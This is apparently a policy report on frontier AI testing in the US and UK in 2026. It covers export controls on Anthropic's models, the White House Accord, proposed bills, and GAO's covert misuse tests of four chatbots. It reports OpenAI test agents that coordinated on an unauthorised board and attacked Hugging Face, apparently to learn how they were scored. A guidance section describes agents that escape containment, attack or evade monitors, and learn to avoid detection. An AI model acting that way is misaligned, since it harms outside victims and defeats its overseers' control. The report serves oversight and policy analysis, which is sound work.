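The government has published no evidence of its own. A US official told Axios that the government ran tests once it became clear that the issue needed attention. It is unknown which agency ran the tests, what the results were, or whether the testing was complete before the letter went out.

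Officials were already worried about who had access to Anthropic's models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Some news accounts named SK Telecom, which denied any link to China. Amazon's report may therefore have prompted controls that part of the government already wanted. This would help explain why the letter mentioned foreign military intelligence and not weak safeguards.

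On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked which evaluations the decision was based on, who took part in them, and whether the department had held other models to the same standard. They wanted answers by 26 June, but the department does not appear to have published any.

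### What ended the suspension

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. According to the US official, they wanted to show that the company had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its changes insufficient. Anthropic then trained a new classifier to screen requests. The company says that in over 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported, but that it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

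Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI's findings are not public. If CAISI thought this highly of the old safeguards, the case for taking Fable offline was weak. The official's account suggests that CAISI was less satisfied, at least at first.

Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 again to a list of approved organisations. He withdrew them on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable became available again the next day. His final letter records three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The exact terms are undisclosed. Spencer Fane notes that the Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if circumstances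 change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, and that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides no hearing or appeal.

Anthropic separately promised the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to provide staff to work alongside the evaluators and computing power for their tests. Anthropic presented these commitments partly as a continuation of its earlier work with the government, but it announced them on the day the government lifted the controls.

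### How free developers are to refuse

Neither dispute began with a refusal to be tested, so neither proves that the government punishes developers who decline. But officials did treat the June order as more than voluntary. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), they complain that Anthropic failed to "honor" it, although compliance is optional and the order has a clause against licensing. Another official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration.

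OpenAI's next release is the best evidence of an effect on other companies. According to Spencer Fane, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after a government request. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that OpenAI also complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two newest models in one evening, which probably influenced its decision to limit the release, though it may also have had its own reasons to be cautious.

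Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the trusted-partner rule could become a weapon, and some remarks by officials and their associates fit that warning. One official recalled that "everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor", and a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might settle the matter. Cato is not neutral in Anthropic's case, though, because it joined FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), which supported the company in California.

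The White House denies that the two disputes are connected. Officials gave a technical reason for singling out Anthropic, saying that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. CAISI's scores partly support this explanation, since the earlier Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits but not on hacking challenges.

There is a case for some compulsory power whether or not officials were right about Fable. Under the testing agreements, CAISI cannot stop a release or withdraw a model. If a developer disputes a serious finding while millions of people are using the model, officials can only keep asking the developer to act. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

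Export controls are a poor substitute for such a process. They restrict users by nationality, although an American criminal could misuse a flaw in the safeguards as easily as a foreign one. In this case, organisations using Mythos 5 to defend their networks also lost access to it. The advantage of export controls is speed. Both models were offline within about five hours of the letter, and a law that gave developers notice and a hearing would need an emergency procedure to act as quickly.

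## The White House Accord, the Super Intelligence Force and the testing centre's new position

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of about 1,200 AI agents. It meant to keep them isolated, but between 11 and 13 July agents from the test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. A week later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

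CAISI's testing agreements would probably not have prevented these breaches, which came from tests that the developers ran themselves. The agreements let government staff examine a model before and after its release, but only the developer can watch a model throughout its training and stop it at once. The government therefore had both practical and political reasons to turn to the companies' own controls. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

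### What the companies promised

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Meta and Nvidia were not among the five developers that had CAISI agreements in May. Microsoft had one of those agreements but did not sign the Accord.

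The Accord commits each company to four layers of "controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways, as had happened in July.
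- **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator.** This outsider separately assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
- **An independent committee of the board of directors.** It receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

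Large American companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. But the law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited by an outside firm, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. Under the Accord, the auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the reports or send them to the government.

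The four layers give government evaluators no role either. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, so they will largely write the rules that their auditors apply. The Accord does not cancel CAISI's agreements, but a developer could keep every promise in the Accord without showing the government a model.

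The Accord's auditor assesses whether a company's safety controls work as the company intended, whereas a CAISI evaluator measures what a model can do. Such an audit could be very useful. For example, an auditor who had tried to pass a message between two of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents might have discovered the problem before July. But a company that intended its controls to do little could pass the audit and still have a dangerous model.

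The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Parts of the text set out what the companies "believe", the kind of wording that the former negotiator in Homeland Security News Wire criticised. The text also describes the companies as "committed" to the controls and audits, but a court could not enforce either wording. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

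Zuckerberg called the Accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. People would have better reason for that confidence if they could read the audits. The signatories accepted in the Accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves.

### A new official name for AI

On the day of the signing, Trump also issued Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the order directs federal agencies, as far as the law permits, to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents.

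Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* explains that, for now, the order gives "superintelligence" the definition of artificial intelligence already in Title 15 of the US Code. Researchers normally use the word for a system far more capable than any human, but this definition is broad enough to include a program that recommends films. In a federal document, "SI agents" therefore means AI agents in general, however capable they are.

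CAISI changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center. In November, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office. The order does not require changes to existing regulations, contracts or grants, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, so it presumably leaves the testing agreements unchanged.

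The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose to Congress a new statutory definition and matching changes to existing laws. This could matter more than the new names, because a statute's definition determines which systems it covers.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social on 4 October. Its task is to coordinate the federal government's work on AI and its contacts with outside groups, including AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

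Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. He became director only on 3 August. During Trump's first term, he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as external participants. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The leaders report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

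Hegseth, Bessent and Sacks had all taken part in the government's disputes with Anthropic earlier in the year. They know the subject well, but Anthropic may struggle to see them as neutral. The leadership also gives more weight to security agencies than to the Commerce Department, which houses the testing centre. The NSA, which decides which models count as covered frontier models under the June order, belongs to the intelligence community that Clayton heads.

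The White House did not release the Force's charter, but UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* summarises reports by the Wall Street Journal and Politico on a copy of it. The Force is to study risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply, as well as biological dangers. It has 120 days to report to Trump and Wiles on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of overregulation. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

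The charter also raises the possibility of automated alerts and of a law requiring AI developers to notify the government of security breaches, hacking attacks and cases in which someone gets around a model's safeguards. Until Trump revoked it, Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report the results of their own safety tests. A duty to report incidents would be narrower but more useful in an emergency, because officials would learn about an event while they could still warn other targets. The Force can only recommend such a law. It is also looking at what the government could do with existing powers, according to STL.News, which cites Reuters.

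Clayton expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue and has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Both can compel the firms they supervise to hand over information, so Clayton will need Congress if he wants to copy them closely. He also told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", which suggests he would be reluctant to accept anything that slowed American developers.

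Democrats in Congress criticised the Force for this lack of authority. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it had no durable strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Politico reported that several influential Republican senators had not heard about the plan before the announcement, which may make the Force's recommendations harder to pass.

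The White House said in early November that Trump had "formally established" the Force, but it does not appear to have published an order or the Force's charter. The Force had apparently published no findings of its own by late November. Trump had also commissioned a separate report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

On 5 November, the Justice Department publicly announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, based on a memorandum of 13 October. The task force is the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group, and it coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the memorandum addresses misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and people or companies committing fraud or other unlawful acts. In the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, nobody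 appears to have told the agents to attack. The task force will also write guidance on how prosecutors should evaluate companies' compliance measures, which might eventually give developers a legal reason to take their internal controls seriously.

### A testing centre without a permanent director

While the White House was building these new structures, the centre that tests models lost two directors. The government hired the first in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director, according to the Associated Press, which does not explain either departure.

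The turnover came during the centre's most demanding months. It renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, signed three more, examined the safeguards on Fable 5 and tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. Developers are more likely to hand over models that lack safeguards if they know and trust the people in charge.

The centre also suddenly stopped publishing its evaluations of the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The exact date of the halt is unclear. The centre and UK AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, so either the halt came soon afterwards or it did not at first apply to Chinese models.

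The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. More of the centre's testing may have become classified, which could explain its silence about unreleased American models, but not about Chinese models that anyone can download. Staff departures may also have left too few people to write reports, or officials may have preferred not to publish.

Outsiders now have to rely mostly on what developers choose to disclose, such as Anthropic's account of the centre's tests on Fable.

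The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, even though the leading American developers are far ahead of their British competitors. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company has good reasons to want a capable tester, since criminals might otherwise have been the first to find the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

A shortage of money can also make the centre depend on the companies it examines. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised to supply staff and computing power for government tests. This may improve the tests, but an evaluator with enough computing power of its own would be freer to run experiments the developer would not have chosen. Several bills in Congress would give the centre more money or a permanent basis in law.

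### Closer to the White House

The same Associated Press story reported on 8 November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the discussions and spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The story does not name the office, and it is unclear what reporting "informally" involves. It could mean an occasional phone call, or White House staff seeing draft findings and commenting on them.

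Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts could do this work. A company in conflict with the administration, as Anthropic was for much of 2026, might instead fear that officials would exaggerate a flaw in its model.

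The centre never had much formal protection from this kind of pressure. The commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss, renamed it and rewrote its tasks in 2025, although the story calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. Biden's October 2024 memorandum had already required the institute, as it was then, to report to the White House, but that memorandum was public and also required the institute to share its findings with the developer and other agencies. An informal arrangement leaves no comparable record, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an official had asked for a change.

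Others argue that working closely with the White House could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Even excellent tests may have no effect on policy if nobody in the White House consults the evaluator. Events of the past year give this argument some support. The June order on cyber-capable models bypassed the centre, but senior officials paid attention to the centre in the Fable dispute, and its doubts about Anthropic's first changes seem to have delayed the model's return.

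The centre could have this influence without letting political staff shape its findings. It could brief the White House and also publish an unclassified version of each report, which would make it much harder for anyone to alter a result quietly. The halt in publication removes this safeguard just as the new reporting line makes it more important.

### Ten practices for when an agent escapes control

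The centre still published some guidance. On 16 October, together with the NSA and CISA, it released ten voluntary practices for dealing with incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that let agents work on long tasks with little human supervision. The National Law Review (2026) describes them in detail.

The agencies introduced the term "SI control incident" for an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and in doing so compromise the rules, controls or security measures that the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. These limits can be implicit, so an agent may cause a control incident by doing something its operator never thought to forbid. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

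A control incident is one caused by an AI system, while an ordinary cybersecurity incident is one that targets a computer system. The Hugging Face breach appears to have been both, because OpenAI's agents went beyond the limits of their test and attacked another company's systems. Control incidents can also happen without hacking. For example, an AI system could make an unauthorised payment, send a message to an outsider, or use physical machinery without authorisation.

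The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused. If a criminal hijacked an agent, as the centre's staff did with ChatGPT Agent in 2025, the result would not count as a control incident, because the agent would be following someone's instructions, though not the operator's. This separates agents that are too easy to deceive from agents that exceed their task unprompted. The two problems need different remedies, but investigators may not know at first which one they are dealing with.

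The 2025 AI Action Plan did not include evasion of human control among the dangers the government should test for, and the commerce secretary had told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". By October 2026, the agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had demonstrated the risk of AI evading human control. The practices set out how companies should prepare for this risk but do not add it to the government's own tests.

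| Stage | Practices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff ready to respond | Agents run on single-use machines and reach only approved network addresses |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors | Decoys called "canaries" reveal agents that have left their permitted area |
| Respond | Collect and keep evidence; stop the activity | The system automatically halts affected agents and pauses similar ones |
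| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | Staff replay the incident to confirm that the new controls would have caught it |
| Report | Work with affected parties; notify the government; inform the public | The company gives the victim's investigators timelines and transcripts |

The agencies want companies to design their controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. They also warn against trusting automated monitors too much. An agent's output may contain an attack on the software that reads it, so companies should try to break their own monitors and keep agents away from the logs. After an incident, people should verify the key facts, and any AI system that helps them should come from a different model family, since a model from the same family might share the weakness that caused the incident.

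Recovery is especially difficult if the incident happened during training, because a model learns from how its actions are rewarded or penalised. Suppose an agent breaks out of its test environment and finds the answers. If the company keeps that high score in the training data, the model may learn to break out more often. If the company instead penalises only the attempts its monitor caught, the model may learn to avoid the monitor. The agencies therefore recommend "training-safe recovery", procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

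The practices could fill some of the gaps in the Accord. Like the Accord, they recommend independent external auditors, but they also describe individual controls that an auditor could check. They call for a structured risk assessment before a company starts a training run or an evaluation. The company's leaders still decide whether to start or resume, and they only have to be satisfied with the risk.

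The document is expressly not legal guidance, but the lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect its practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If an agent damaged another firm's systems, that firm could ask in court why the developer had ignored published government advice. Insurers and business customers might ask the same question before signing a contract.

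Legal risk may also make companies cautious about following some of the advice. Saved models, logs and records of an agent's reasoning help investigators, but they can become evidence in a lawsuit, and keeping them can conflict with rules on deleting personal data. The document does not address legal privilege, which can protect some internal investigations from disclosure.

Once a company has met its legal reporting duties, the agencies ask it to voluntarily share information about control incidents and near-misses with the centre and the NSA. They want to know what an agent did without permission and why, as well as which systems it compromised. The centre could learn from these reports about failures inside companies that its own model tests would miss. Reports of near-misses will be the hardest to collect, because there may be no victim to complain and the developer may be the only one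 who knows what happened.

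## Congress and the attempt to put federal testing into law

No statute establishes the testing centre or gives it any power over developers. It can therefore only ask companies to report near-misses, and the next administration could rewrite its tasks again, or close it, without a vote in Congress. The agreements depend on the developers' consent, and a new administration could renegotiate them too. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider whether to keep relying on voluntary cooperation or to require tests of some models before release.

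### What the White House asked Congress to do

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 20 March, a few weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos. Unlike the 2025 Action Plan, it explicitly asks Congress to pass laws, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* (2026) points out. The framework's seven parts cover topics ranging from child protection to worker training.

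The framework makes one recommendation about frontier models, in a part that otherwise covers electricity bills, scams and small businesses. It calls on Congress to ensure that national security agencies have "sufficient technical capacity" to understand what frontier models can do, and that the agencies plan for any resulting concerns, partly by consulting developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) expected little controversy over this. The recommendation puts no duty on developers and does not mention CAISI or testing before release.

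Other parts of the framework could affect testing more. It recommends that Congress rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. It also calls for federal law to override state laws that regulate AI development or penalise developers for what other people do with their models. If Congress enacted only these recommendations, states could no longer require developers to test their models, and federal law would not require it either.

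### A legal basis for the centre

The most modest proposal in Congress, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026, is the latest version of a longstanding bipartisan measure. It would write CAISI into law and have the commerce secretary appoint a director to oversee evaluations of American and competing foreign systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

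Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, included text from this bill in a much larger discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which they released on 4 June. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that overrode state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI (2026). Trahan wrote that news of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to support it.

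The draft authorises $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The centre could also charge fees to large developers and pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. Its director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office. Centre staff now reportedly have an informal channel to the White House, and this would create an official one.

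Even so, the centre would be neither permanent nor independent, because the section that establishes it expires after three years and does not stop the secretary from dismissing the director. The centre would still need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. It could publish information from a company only if the company agreed, and no government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. The draft does not make clear whether these limits also cover test results based on such information. If they do, a developer could block publication of a damaging finding.

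### Private audits or government tests

The draft would make private audits compulsory for "large frontier developers". These are developers that have trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by the centre, to audit it every six months.

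A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must cause this harm by giving non-public help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

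Under the draft, auditors would have a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems. They would report to the centre, whereas auditors under the White House Accord report to the company's own board. They would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. This standard is hard to apply because the auditor has to estimate both the benefits and the risks. A very useful model could also pass with a level of risk that would cause a less useful one to fail.

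The regular audits follow a fixed schedule, so a developer could release a new model the day after one. An auditor who later decided that an earlier finding no longer held would have seven days to tell the centre, which could also order an extra audit. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no requirement to pass an audit before release, but it does mention that auditors would be immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. Immunity may persuade more firms to become auditors, but it also removes one reason for them to be careful.

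In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the government itself test AI models. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme of standardised and classified tests. Every developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Nobody could release such a system, including an open-weight one, without complying.

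The bill has no pass mark, so a developer whose model did badly would get a report on the risks and could still release the model. The bill also does not limit how long the department may take or how often it may ask for more material, so a slow department might delay a release for months.

The department would test for loss of control and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people who run it. Neither danger is on the Action Plan's list. The bill also covers threats to civil liberties, economic competition and "healthy labor markets", which testers could hardly measure by examining one model in a laboratory. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight.

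| | Future of AI Innovation Act, as included in the draft | Great American AI Act, audit and transparency rules | AI Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The centre | Private auditors with a licence from the centre | The Energy Department |
| Which models | American and foreign competitors' systems, with no threshold | Above 10^26 operations, from developers with over $500 million in revenue | Above 10^26 operations, from any developer |
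| Mandatory | No | Yes, every six months | Yes, as a condition of release |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million a day for breaking the transparency rules | At least $1 million a day |
| Expiry | Three years | Three years for the transparency rules | Seven years |
| Status | Part of the discussion draft | Not formally introduced as of June 2026 | In committee, with no action between September 2025 and June 2026 |

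A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year. That could ruin a company just above the draft's revenue threshold, but the largest developers could afford it.

The Congressional Research Service mentions another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would also require evaluations of certain models before deployment.

None of these proposals seemed close to passing in 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers expected the Obernolte–Trahan draft to fail in committee or in the House because some companies and members of Congress opposed it. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that the House Democrats' commission on AI criticised the draft as inadequate. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and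 its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### What the states require

State laws fill part of the gap. Illinois passed a bill on frontier model safety shortly before the federal draft appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Developers there must be audited from 2028. But the federal draft would, for three years, override state laws that specifically target AI development, and DLA Piper thinks this could include three state laws on frontier developers. If Congress passed the draft in early 2027, Illinois might be unable to enforce the audit requirement until 2030. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that supporters of the override argue a single national standard is better for innovation than differing state laws. State audits also cannot replace federal tests that use classified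 information about weapons, and they do not give the federal centre a right to see a model.

### Congress runs its own test

On 18 November 2026, Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO) published the results of covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked GAO to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO had no agreement with the developers and did not tell them about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

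MeriTalk (2026) reported that investigators chose the four platforms using survey and web traffic data. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to one about economic damage from an attack on the electrical grid. They tested each platform once, in spring 2026. All four refused some requests or triggered other safeguards, but investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing.

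The investigators combined the platforms' answers with outside sources and their own experience to write attack plans. They checked the plans by doing research, visiting sites and consulting experts, and judged them "largely viable". The plans contained errors, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date that did not match any scheduled event, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). For safety reasons, GAO did not test every instruction. It also withheld its prompts and did not reveal which platform produced which plan.

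One test per platform is enough to show that a determined person can get such material, but it is very weak evidence of how often this would happen. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not be used to compare the platforms.

Anthropic also objected that GAO had no baseline. Without a second group using ordinary internet searches, nobody can tell how much the chatbots helped. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation. The lack of a baseline is the study's most serious weakness, because a plan that investigators could have written just as quickly with a search engine would be no reason to regulate AI.

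OpenAI complained that the report did not always separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators. OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and judged that three broke its policies. If that count is right, ChatGPT broke OpenAI's rules less than 1% of the time, yet GAO still obtained information it considered usable in an attack. OpenAI then ran the same requests on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which it says refused more often, including on the prompts behind the three failures. The report contains no independent check of these results.

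Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it moderates paid American accounts like GAO's less strictly because they pose a lower risk. All four companies said their safeguards had improved since the tests.

The developers seem to have noticed little of the testing as it happened. One suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. Two removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or faults.

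The centre's agreements give its staff access to unreleased models and to versions without safeguards. GAO had neither, but it tested the products as customers get them, and the developers could not prepare for the test or influence publication. Its report appeared after the centre had stopped publishing its own safety evaluations. GAO made no recommendations because it had examined private products rather than a federal agency.

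Hassan is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. She plans to hold one of its first hearings on AI's risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure, and she will look into requiring more rigorous tests. She also wants stronger safeguards before models are released, regular updates to them, and a duty to report illegal activity to the police. The committee can hold hearings without the president's agreement, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

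### Whether testing should be compulsory

Mandatory testing would cover developers that have not signed testing agreements. It would also give companies the same legal duties regardless of their relations with the administration. A statute could set out a procedure for contesting the government's evidence. Anthropic had no such procedure in the dispute over Fable 5.

*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, argues that the risks of new models are growing "unchecked and underreported". GAO's results partly support this, since all four chatbots had weaknesses that their developers had not removed. But mandatory testing would not necessarily have removed those weaknesses. Government testers broke through the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and Anthropic released it anyway. Hawley and Blumenthal's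 bill would still allow a developer to release a model after such a result.

Some developers want federal rules too. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, proposed a federal framework and warned of cyberattacks, biological misuse and AI that speeds up its own development. Sam Altman met congressional leaders the same week (Khan, 2026). On 9 September, OpenAI went further and called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. OpenAI already submits models for government tests, so a mandatory scheme might require little change from it and would bind competitors that don't submit theirs. The proposal may still be sound, but Congress should check whether smaller developers could meet the same rules.

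The White House has warned that regulation could slow innovation and hurt the United States in its competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). A 30-day test before each release would use up part of the American lead, which CAISI estimates at six to eight months in general ability, but the delays would not add up if developers kept training the next model during each test. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill sets no time limit, and an open-ended test would be much more harmful.

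Legislation is also slow. The bill uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations that Biden used in 2023, and the Energy Department could change it only if Congress approved the new definition by resolution. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* argues that Congress cannot write technical requirements fast enough and should set lasting principles while NIST develops the tests. This would keep the tests current, but NIST would need far more staff.

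A shortage of staff and money is probably the best practical argument against making tests compulsory soon. The Energy Department has secure laboratories and nuclear expertise, but the bill authorises no money for its programme. The bill would also let the department collect the weights of every leading American model, which would make it an attractive target for foreign spies. Under the Obernolte–Trahan draft, a centre that currently has no permanent director would have a year to write rules for auditors and have licensed auditors ready to work. If too few were qualified by then, developers would have to wait or settle for a superficial audit.

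## The United Kingdom: from the 2023 white paper to memoranda with developers

Congress is debating whether to require tests that the American centre can so far run only with developers' consent. Britain's testing body is much better funded, but it has also relied on developers' consent since 2023. In September 2026, a reported White House request to two American companies put the British body's access to new models in doubt.

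### A white paper without a bill

British AI policy began as a plan for growth. The National AI Strategy of September 2021 was a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower", according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). In July 2022 the government proposed six principles for AI, which existing regulators would apply in their own fields through guidance, codes of practice and sandboxes (supervised trials of new products).

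The government presented DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* to Parliament on 29 March 2023. It was a white paper, a policy statement that often comes before a bill, but ministers did not plan to legislate. *UK Government White Paper on AI*, a commentary from the period, contrasts the white paper's five non-statutory principles with the EU's plan for one law covering AI in every sector.

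Regulators can apply such principles to a bank's credit model or a hospital's diagnostic software because they already supervise the bank and the hospital. But a single general-purpose model may write software, answer chemistry questions and give tax advice, so no existing regulator had an obvious reason to examine it before its release.

### Bletchley Park and the new institute

Seven months later, the government tried another way to deal with such models by hosting an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the second day, 2 November 2023, a smaller group met to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists as participants ten countries (not including China), the European Union and most of the leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

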